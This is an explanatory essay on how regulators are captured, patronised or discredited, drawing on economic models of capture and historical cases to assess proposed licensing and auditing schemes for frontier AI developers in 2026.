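# How Regulators Are Captured or Discredited, and What That Means for Licensing and Auditing Frontier AI

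## What capture, patronage and discrediting are, and who oversees frontier AI

Governments create regulators and inspectorates to make an industry do what it would not do on its own, such as ground an unsafe aircraft or report a drug's side effects. Capture, patronage and discrediting are ways these bodies fail. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry uses its influence to bring about policy that departs from the public interest. Patronage is giving posts, budgets or favourable decisions in return for political loyalty. A body is discredited when people stop believing that it is competent and fair, whether or not it deserved to lose their trust.

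The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of capture in 1971, and historians have written about patronage for much longer. Both subjects now matter for artificial intelligence because legislators in Brussels, Washington and several American states have passed or drafted laws under which an outside body examines frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these schemes copy a form of oversight used in an older industry, so there is a record of how that form tends to fail.

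### Three failures that can occur separately

A captured body can keep its good reputation for years. Until early 2019, most of the world's aviation authorities accepted the certificates of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with little checking of their own. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had on several occasions overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's urging. This situation is close to ideal for a manufacturer, because it can influence the certification of its product while others still trust the certificate.

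Patronage can occur without industry influence. In the 1870s the New York Custom House, which inspected and valued most of the goods entering the United States, was full of Republican party workers who paid part of their salaries to the party. Importers gained nothing from this, and until 1874 customs officers kept a share of the fines they levied on merchants.

An honest body can be discredited, too. United Nations weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported over the following months that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Senior American officials had already told the public that inspections would prove little, and the United States invaded in March 2003. The American government afterwards sent the Iraq Survey Group to search the country, and it found no stockpiles either.

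The distinction matters because trying to prevent one failure can make another more likely. If a law bars everyone with industry experience from working at a regulator, the people who appoint its staff can more easily choose loyalists. If critics accuse an honest regulator of capture often enough, they may discredit it, and an industry can easily ignore a discredited regulator.

### What counts as capture

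Scholars have defined capture in many ways. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) drew on that literature in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and concluded that capture requires both a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that caused it. Outcomes include the content of a rule, the way officials enforce it, and the structure of the body in charge, so an agency with excellent rules but no money to enforce them can be captured.

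Industry participation alone satisfies neither condition. If a developer tells an agency that its test for bioweapons knowledge gives false readings, and the agency fixes the test, the industry has changed public policy and the public is better off. If the developer's advice instead leaves the test so easy that a dangerous model passes, that is capture, though the meeting and the people in it may be the same. If the agency writes a useless test without any help, that is ordinary incompetence, even if developers profit from it.

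Regulators also need the industry's help, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable for that reason. They also report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. These figures show that companies tried to influence policy, but to establish capture one would need to know what the policy would have been otherwise.

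The public-interest condition is harder to apply than the influence condition. Wei and colleagues don't settle which AI policy outcomes are in the public interest, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for and some of its goals conflict. I think this means two observers can agree on every fact about how a licensing rule was adopted and still disagree about what counts as capture. One may call the rule capture because she thinks catastrophic risks from AI are remote and the rule only shields incumbents, while the other may call its later repeal capture because he thinks the risks are real. People can also allege capture as a tactic, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about it, which seem to serve the complaining company's own interests.

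Corrosive capture, a term from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, weakens rules or their enforcement, while entry-barrier capture uses strict rules to keep new competitors out. Stigler's theory was about entry barriers. Established firms welcome a licensing requirement when they can meet it and newcomers cannot. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI mean only this kind when they talk about regulatory capture.

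The experts interviewed worried more about corrosion. When asked what capture in AI policy would look like, they mainly described an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. There were only 17 of them, drawn from academia, government and civil society, so the interviews are evidence of what people in those circles fear but don't measure how often capture happens.

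Corrosive capture calls for a stricter rule and more inspectors, while capture that creates an entry barrier calls for a lighter rule or an exemption for small firms. A rule can have both problems if complying with it is expensive enough to deter newcomers and officials rarely enforce it against firms already in the market.

### Licensing, auditing and evaluation

Three kinds of oversight recur in proposals for AI, and people often use their names loosely. Suppose a company has just finished training a model.

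An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators might record how far it gets when told to break into a simulated computer network. The result is a measurement that nobody is required to act on.

An audit is an outside check of whether the developer meets a stated standard or keeps its own commitments. The auditor examines the company as well as the model, checking whether staff ran the tests the company promised, who saw the results, and whether the safeguards described to the public were switched on.

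Licensing means that an activity may not begin or continue without prior permission. A company must wait for approval before it releases a model, whereas under an audit regime it can release the model unless somebody intervenes. Delays by the regulator therefore mostly harm the applicant under licensing and the public under auditing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal oversight of frontier AI, contains two kinds of audit. In the first, a third party checks each year whether a developer has substantially complied with its own published framework, the document that describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that promises little and does it will pass this audit. In the second, a licensed private body assesses whether the framework itself is adequate. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's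 anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. It is far from obvious how an assessor would quantify either the benefits or the risk.

Licensing and auditing both depend on evaluation, which is the least mature of the three. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy specialists argue that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks saturate, nobody reports the uncertainty in results, and a certificate issued one day does not cover a system that changes the next. Examiners who lack a reliable measure of their own have more reason to accept the developer's.

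All of this can be voluntary. An external authority imposes oversight when a statute, executive order or treaty requires the developer to submit to it, even if the developer changes its mind. Not every executive order creates such a duty. President Trump signed one on advanced AI security on 2 June 2026, but as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains, it only directs agencies to build a framework through which developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using that framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

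Conversely, a company can write much of a duty that the law then enforces. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would draft its own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements, and would then be legally bound to follow it. The industry could therefore try to influence its obligations through both the minimum requirements and the drafts.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The table lists the main schemes. Rows for bills and proposals describe how they would work if adopted. "IVO" stands for independent verification organization, a private body approved by government to examine AI developers.

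| Who imposes it | Who examines | Who pays | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, by the AI Act (EU AI Office) | AI Office staff, or experts the European Commission appoints | EU budget | European Commission |
| Nobody; developers agree to testing (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | The center's staff | US federal budget | The center has no such power |
| Nobody; developers agree to testing (UK AI Security Institute) | The institute's staff | UK government | The institute has no such power |
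| Illinois, by statute (SB 315) | Outside auditor | Developer | Nobody through the audit itself |
| California, by SB 813 as introduced in 2025; developers opt in | Private body that the state designates | Developer | Nobody; the private body can withhold certification |
| California, by AB 1405 in its 2025 text; duties fall on auditors | Auditors enrolled with the state | Audited company | Nobody |
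| US Congress, by the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill | Third-party auditor; also an IVO for the very largest developers | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order |
| US Congress, by the American AI Security Act (Rep. Gottheimer), a bill | National Security Agency | US federal budget | In effect the National Security Agency, if it meets its deadline |
| Nobody at first, later a condition of US deployment (Demis Hassabis's Standards Body), a proposal | The new body | Unsettled; its model is industry-funded | Unsettled; non-participants could eventually not deploy |

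Developers pay the private examiners who assess their models, so private schemes look more exposed to capture. Taxpayers pay for government examiners, but politicians appoint whoever has the power to stop a model, if anyone does, so government schemes look more exposed to patronage. Either kind of scheme can still suffer from both problems.

#### Europe and the two testing institutes

The EU has the strongest oversight powers already in law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, fine the provider, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer does not need a licence to put its model on the European market, and the Commission acts afterwards if it finds cause. The AI Office sits inside the Commission and answers to it, so it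 is not independent of the body that also negotiates trade and industrial policy.

The American and British institutes examine models because developers let them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is similar but less secure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his own department, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes, and another secretary could dissolve it. A draft bill of June 2026 would have written the center into statute, with funding of $100 million a year according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

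According to a Council on Foreign Relations publication, outside evaluators in the United States need the company's consent, which it grants at its own discretion, release by release, under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that relies on the company's goodwill for access has an obvious reason to be agreeable. That doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, but a statutory right of access would remove this pressure to be agreeable.

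Formal powers also don't fully explain who can stop a model in America. In July 2026 the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited recent White House clampdowns on advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. Lieu wanted the federal government to have clear authority and a clear process for shutting models down.

#### Illinois and California

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit. An audit law gives the public an outside assessment of what a developer has done, but the developer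 still decides whether to release a model.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, had the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer gained a defence against certain lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification was optional, so the scheme falls outside oversight imposed by external authority, although the legal protection was a sizeable incentive to seek it. That protection also gave developers a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, and the attorney general's scrutiny of the certifiers was the safeguard against this.

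The 2025 text of AB 1405 required people who audit AI systems to enrol with a state agency and meet standards of conduct. Such a register can help the public find out who is checking AI companies, but it does not require developers to undergo an audit.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It is the most detailed American proposal, and it places heavier duties on larger developers. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

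Sponsors present the tiers as protection for small firms. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin says the bill covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and spares startups. The tiers address the worry about entry barriers, at least for now, but do less to prevent corrosion. The bill puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge and lets that official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If a small company learns to build a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress can extend the rules to cover it.

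Large developers would hire the annual compliance auditor themselves. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules block the crudest way to buy a favorable result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Very large developers would in addition retain an IVO, which reports at least every six months. The procedure runs as follows:

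- The IVO sends its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot negotiate the findings before the government sees them.
- The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections.
- Within seven more days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- The developer reports to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment and publishes a redacted copy.

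If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

This bill licenses the examiners. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It loses its licence if models it verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes this approach because competing examiners can improve their methods and the government can drop those whose work proves unreliable. But the licensing official is the main check on examiners, because the bill also shields licensed examiners from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

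Developers themselves need only register, rather than qualify for a licence. A large developer must pay a fee and keep a current disclosure statement on file before it may build or operate a frontier model. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the registration section gives the Under Secretary no safety criterion for refusing it.

The emergency order comes closest to control over release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. According to Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any federal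 actor to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would presumably rule out informal clampdowns from the White House. The decision would rest with the Secretary alone, because the text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires consultation with the Under Secretary but states that the Under Secretary's agreement is not needed.

Critics attack the bill from both sides. The Washington Examiner reported that industry complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credits the bill with letting the government halt deployment, but objects that it leaves companies to decide for themselves whether a high-risk model is worth releasing. I think that objection is right in the ordinary case, because a developer can still release a model after an IVO calls its safeguards inadequate, unless the danger is imminent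 enough for an emergency order.

The bill is not law and may not survive in this form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

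The July text bars states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and the summary from Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among its targets. Under her reported changes, the federal law would displace only state laws less strict than itself. The changes would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

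#### Mandatory review and the Standards Body

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, and it is now before two House committees. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

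Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. This makes the bill the closest in the table to licensing, although a developer may release its model anyway if the government misses its deadline. Whoever controls the NSA's staffing would therefore control how often reviews constrain developers, since an overworked agency would approve models by default. Gottheimer argues for using a spy agency because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The argument about clearances is strong, but it also means that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reviews were any good.

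Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the remaining proposal on 14 July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. Such bodies usually operate under a government agency, which for FINRA is the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to a Council on Foreign Relations summary of the plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The companies would have helped to shape the tests before the tests became binding.

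The same authors think a FINRA-like body could be a reasonable answer, and they list what the proposal leaves open, including who would finance the body and whether it would have a guaranteed right to see the models. Their most direct concern is industry money, which they compare to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because of that arrangement. FINRA guards against industry influence with a board on which public governors outnumber industry ones, but the authors note a persistent concern that the public members' interests drift over time. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

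## Economic models of why organised industries win

An industry has far fewer votes than its customers, yet it often obtains rules that cost them money. Economists explain this with ordinary incentives, and most of their models don't require cash bribes or foolish voters. Economists disagree about how much an industry can get and what a legislature can do to stop it.

### Small groups with large stakes

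Most of these models start from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would move $1 billion from 100 million households to five firms of equal size. Each firm would gain $200 million and each household would lose $10. A firm that spent $20 million on lawyers and lobbyists to get the rule adopted would still come out $180 million ahead, even if the other four firms spent nothing. A household that spent an afternoon reading about the rule would use up time worth more than the $10 it stood to lose.

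The households have just as much at stake in total. If each gave $5, they would have $500 million to fight the rule. But one household's $5 makes no noticeable difference to the result, and a household that gives nothing gets the same protection if the campaign succeeds. Economists call this free riding. The five firms are tempted to free ride too, but they can easily see which of them hasn't paid, and any one firm gains enough to act alone.

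Collecting the money is also expensive when the group is large. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988) suggested a simple formula. If a group has a total stake of Δ and n members, and it costs f to collect from each member, the group can spend at most Δ − nf on influencing officials. If collection cost $6 per household, the 100 million households would have $400 million of their $1 billion left to spend. At $10 per household, they would have nothing left. The five firms could spend $1 million each on coordinating and still have nearly all of their stake left to spend.

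Engstrom (2013) treats this difference between concentrated and diffuse stakes as the classic account of capture, and people still use it in arguments about AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that badly designed technology rules have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI mostly to general law, such as liability for causing harm, which judges adapt case by case.

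Olson's argument doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because a well-organised industry can also block rules it doesn't want. Consider a safety rule that would cost five developers $200 million each and save 100 million households $10 each in expected harm. The developers are again the better-organised side, but here they want the legislature to do nothing. So the argument gives us a reason to suspect corrosive capture where there is no rule, as well as entry-barrier capture where there is one.

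### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used Olson's reasoning to explain what industries want from government and what they give in return. According to a Chicago Booth account of his work, he had argued in the early 1960s that regulators had little effect because customers and capital could move too easily, but he gradually dropped this view as contrary evidence accumulated. By 1971 he claimed that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

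In Stigler's account, political parties sell regulation. They need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both through campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Voters are poorly placed to resist because they vote rarely and have to judge hundreds of policies at once. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, while hardly anyone will vote for him because of any one refusal.

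Stigler argued that industries ask for regulation rather than cash because a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but new refiners would have entered to share it. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new firms. An industry might also ask the government to fix prices or to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine.

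Stigler thought that industries get only some of what they want from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the percentage fell as refineries got larger. Official procedures cause delay and expense. Outsiders can also influence decisions, such as whether a railway may abandon an unprofitable line.

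Stigler tested the theory twice. His first test concerned state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways in the 1920s. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s. He expected looser limits in three kinds of state: those where farmers owned many trucks, those where the average railway haul was long (trucks competed mainly over short distances), and those with good roads. He ran a regression across the states, and all three variables had the expected effect and were statistically significant. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

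The truck results fit the theory, but they also fit rival explanations. For example, as Stigler recognised, a legislature that cared only about the public would also set lower limits where the roads were weak. Trucking was the regulated industry and it mostly lost, so the test is better evidence that organised groups shape rules than that an industry captures its own regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that Stigler's main examples were largely the work of state legislatures, with agencies playing a smaller part. Those examples are therefore better evidence of how lawmakers write a statute than of what happens to an inspectorate afterwards.

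Stigler's second test asked when each state began to license various occupations. Licensing keeps out competitors by making it a crime to work without a licence. He predicted that an occupation would win licensing earlier if it was large and if its members lived in big cities, where they could organise more easily. The evidence was weak. All nine statistically significant coefficients had the predicted sign, but more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and those often had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, city living had a reliable effect but size did not. The estimate implies that an occupation located entirely in large cities would have won licensing about 12 years sooner than one with no members there.

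Some of the weakness probably came from the data. For example, Stigler had to use the characteristics of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had licensed them by 1910. One result for veterinarians does support him. Their customers are livestock farmers, who therefore have a reason to organise against licensing, and states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

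Stigler called part of this evidence a "modicum" of support. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits him with opening regulation to political analysis, but rejects the inference that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. A ProMarket essay calls his empirical work crude and notes that he ran only the most basic regressions and did not check whether the results held under other methods.

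### Peltzman's vote-seeking regulator

Sam Peltzman published a more general version of Stigler's theory in 1976. In his model, the regulator wants political support from both producers, who like high profits, and consumers, who like low prices. The regulator raises the price only as long as the extra support from producers exceeds the support lost among consumers.

An invented example shows why the industry rarely gets everything. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. A monopolist would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. At a price of 45 it would sell 55 units and earn 2,475, so the regulator can give consumers a 10% price cut while taking only 1% of the firm's profit. Cutting the price by another 5 would cost the firm 75 more, and the next cut of 5 would cost it 125. The regulator will set the price below 50, by an amount that depends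 on how well each side has organised.

In symbols, the regulator maximises support M(p, π), which falls with the price p and rises with profit π. At the price the regulator chooses,

dπ/dp = −(∂M/∂p) / (∂M/∂π).

The right-hand side is positive whenever consumers' votes count for anything. A monopolist would raise its price until dπ/dp reached zero, so the regulated price must be lower than the monopoly price.

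The model explains why regulators sometimes disappoint the industries they regulate, which Stigler could only treat as an exception. But it is hard to refute, because any price between cost and the monopoly level is consistent with some balance of political power. A researcher has to measure that balance separately before the price can count as evidence.

Laffont and Tirole say economists moved toward Peltzman's broader view because of the rise of consumer groups and the regulatory experience of the 1970s. Within ten years of Stigler's article, Congress had also removed many of the controls on airlines and trucking that seemed to benefit those industries. Peltzman later concluded, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that capture theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but does not easily explain the "social regulation" of the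 same period, such as environmental rules. The post suggests that capture is more likely where a government sets prices and controls entry. Oversight of frontier AI would mostly resemble health and safety regulation, but a licensing scheme would also control entry.

### An agency that can keep quiet

After Stigler and Peltzman's work on what regulators decide, Laffont and Tirole wrote about what regulators know. Their model, circulated in 1988 and published in a journal in 1991, has a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency has the time and expertise to learn things about the firm that the legislature cannot, and it can withhold what it learns.

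The firm in the model is a monopoly with either good or bad technology, and its managers can also cut costs by working harder. The legislature reimburses the firm's costs and pays it a fee. It can see what the firm spends, but not whether low spending results from good technology or hard work. A firm with good technology can therefore work less, let its costs rise to those of a hard-working firm with bad technology, and collect the fee intended for that firm.

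Economists call the resulting extra profit an information rent. Let ψ(e) be the burden on managers of making effort e, and let Δβ be the cost advantage of good technology. If the legislature's terms call for effort e from a firm with bad technology, a firm with good technology can match that firm's costs with effort e − Δβ. Its rent is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ).

The rent grows with e because the legislature has to pay more for harder work, and the pretender collects the higher fee without doing that work.

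The agency now investigates, and may or may not find proof of which technology the firm has. It can hide proof but cannot forge it, so if it finds proof, it either reports the truth or claims to have found nothing. If the proof shows bad technology, the firm doesn't care what the agency reports, because it earns no rent either way. If the proof shows good technology, a truthful report would eliminate the firm's rent, so the firm would pay the agency to hide the proof.

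Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. Laffont and Tirole list subtler favours, including the prospect of a job, personal friendship, help for politicians who have influence over the agency, and not publicly criticising the agency's management. These favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. A job offer carries legal risk, for instance, and most people would rather have money than an expensive dinner.

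Suppose silence is worth 100 to the firm and each unit of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1.25. The firm can then offer the agency a benefit of at most 100 / 1.25 = 80. If the agency earns at least 80 more by reporting proof than by claiming to have found nothing, the firm cannot profitably buy its silence. The general condition is

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ,

where s₁ is the agency's income when it reports good technology, s₀ is its income when it reports nothing, and λ is the extra cost to the firm of passing on one unit of benefit. Here λ is 0.25, and 1.25 × 80 is exactly 100.

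The legislature can satisfy this condition by paying a larger reward, but only when the agency produces proof of good technology. If half of all firms have good technology and half of all investigations succeed, the legislature pays the 80 a quarter of the time, or 20 on average. That money comes from taxes, which do some economic damage. Laffont and Tirole cite estimates of about 30 cents of damage for each dollar raised in the United States.

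The other remedy is to reduce the firm's stake. The legislature can make it less profitable to pretend to have bad technology by reimbursing more of the costs of a firm that appears to have it and demanding less effort from that firm. If this cuts the value of silence from 100 to 60, the necessary reward falls from 80 to 48. But a firm whose technology really is bad then has less reason to cut costs, and its customers pay more. The best policy in the model combines both remedies. Ethics laws can also help. If they raised the cost of a favour from 1.25 to 2, a reward of 50 would be enough even with the full stake of 100.

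Both remedies have counterparts in AI oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, an examiner can lose its licence if models it verified fall short. This discourages examiners from staying silent about bad results, but the penalty applies only if someone later discovers the failure. A legislature could also reduce what a developer loses from an honest report by letting a model with a bad test result go on the market under extra safeguards. Developers might then take less care to avoid bad results.

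In the model's solution, nobody takes a bribe because the legislature sets terms that make bribery unprofitable. The threat of capture still raises prices and weakens cost control. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules written to prevent it hidden underneath. The firm also ends up with a smaller rent than it would if it could not influence the agency, so the ability to capture its regulator can leave an industry worse off.

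In another result, a firm earns a larger rent when people harmed by its plant's pollution are better organised, which contradicts the idea that the highest bidder wins. If the agency hides proof that the firm's technology is bad, the legislature settles for lower output, and the plant's neighbours breathe cleaner air. They too would pay the agency to hide proof, though in different circumstances from the firm, so the two groups' pressures add up instead of cancelling. The firm's customers want high output, which requires a well-informed legislature, so they would gain nothing by paying the agency to hide proof, however well they organised. The result about the neighbours depends on the legislature being unable to shut the firm down. If it can, strong environmental groups may well hurt the firm.

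The model also assumes that the legislature serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. Legislators who themselves want favours from the industry have little reason to fund a reward for the agency's honesty. The assumption that the agency cannot forge proof is a particular problem for AI. If there is no settled way to measure a dangerous capability, an examiner may be able to defend several interpretations of the same test, and it would be hard for anyone to show that the examiner had hidden something.

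Firms can use threats as well. Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella modelled capture by threat in 2003. Carpenter and Moss describe how an official who wants to serve the public may back down for fear of political or legal retaliation. A threat that works can take the firm very little effort, because it never has to be carried out. Dal Bó's 2006 literature review, on which Wei and colleagues based part of their definition of capture, covers both bribes and coercion.

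### Whether commissions decay with age

Political scientists had offered an explanation before Stigler. In 1952 Samuel Huntington argued that an agency needs political allies to survive. His example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created in 1887 to regulate the railways. He argued that the commission had come to depend on the railways for support and favoured them over competing forms of transport. In 1955 Marver Bernstein generalised this into a life cycle, in which a young commission, created by a public campaign, fights the industry, then settles into routine in maturity and protects the industry in old age.

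Both men drew on a letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to get the commission abolished. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Historians and politicians have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss object that it contains only a prediction by an interested observer, which is no evidence that the commission later did what Olney expected.

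The economists' models give an agency's age a much smaller role. Stigler left little room for an early period of vigorous regulation, because he thought industries usually acquire their regulation from the start. He thought criticising the commission for favouring railways was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that only a change in its political support would change the commission. In Laffont and Tirole's condition, age can matter only through the stake, the reward or the cost of favours. That cost may fall as officials and managers become friends, but a new ethics law can raise it again.

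Olson's argument suggests why an agency might weaken over time. A scandal can make millions of households pay attention for a few months, long enough for a legislature to create a regulator. Most households then stop paying attention, while the five firms in the example still have $200 million each at stake. Another scandal or a well-funded advocacy group could reverse this tendency.

The Interstate Commerce Commission itself is a counterexample to the supposed law. Its supervision was nominal in 1892 largely because the courts had limited its powers. Congress gave it authority to set maximum rates in 1906, and in 1911, when it was 24 years old, it refused the railways a general rate increase. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, examines other long-established American regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration, and finds capture far from complete. The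 Tobin Project's contents list for the book places many of these cases in a section on misdiagnosed capture and regulatory success, so they are not a random sample and can't show how common decay is.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly than Wei and colleagues, since they count only consistent or repeated departures from the public interest that the industry intended. They set three requirements for anyone who alleges it:

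- State what the public interest requires in the case, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could show the claim to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Researchers often skip the last requirement. Stigler did so openly in 1975, when he wrote that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that because every regulation redistributes income, anyone who looks for winners will find some, along with an organisation that represents them. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists other reasons why a decision might match an industry's wishes. For example, the public and the industry may want the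 same thing, or the agency may have good reason to give weight to certain features of the firms.

Carpenter and Moss show how published claims of capture fall short of proving it. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the workplace limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. But they could also have stopped because of inertia, public support for the rule, or the general difficulty of changing American policy. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and they called this predation. Their figures measured who gained and who lost, but didn't establish that the winners had brought about that outcome.

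Popular claims of capture often rest on weaker evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the offshore drilling regulator a rubber stamp for BP and a striking example of capture. Inspectors had been socialising with industry managers, which was good reason for suspicion. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him. They think federal airline licensing comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but even there they find industry action hard to prove.

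The House committee's findings on the 737 MAX come closer to meeting the third requirement than most of these examples do, because they link specific decisions to pressure from Boeing.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that a standard this strict will miss some real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common. The hardest cases involve what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions through long contact with it. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms set out to shape those assumptions and the public lost as a result. An agency could therefore adopt an industry's outlook completely, with bad consequences, and still not meet their definition if firms hadn't intended to influence it.

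Better measurement would be of limited help because, as Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, people with different values will still disagree about what counts as capture. A ProMarket essay suggests scoring agency decisions against an agreed index of capture, but concedes that there are no accepted metrics, nor enough qualified people to apply them without bias.

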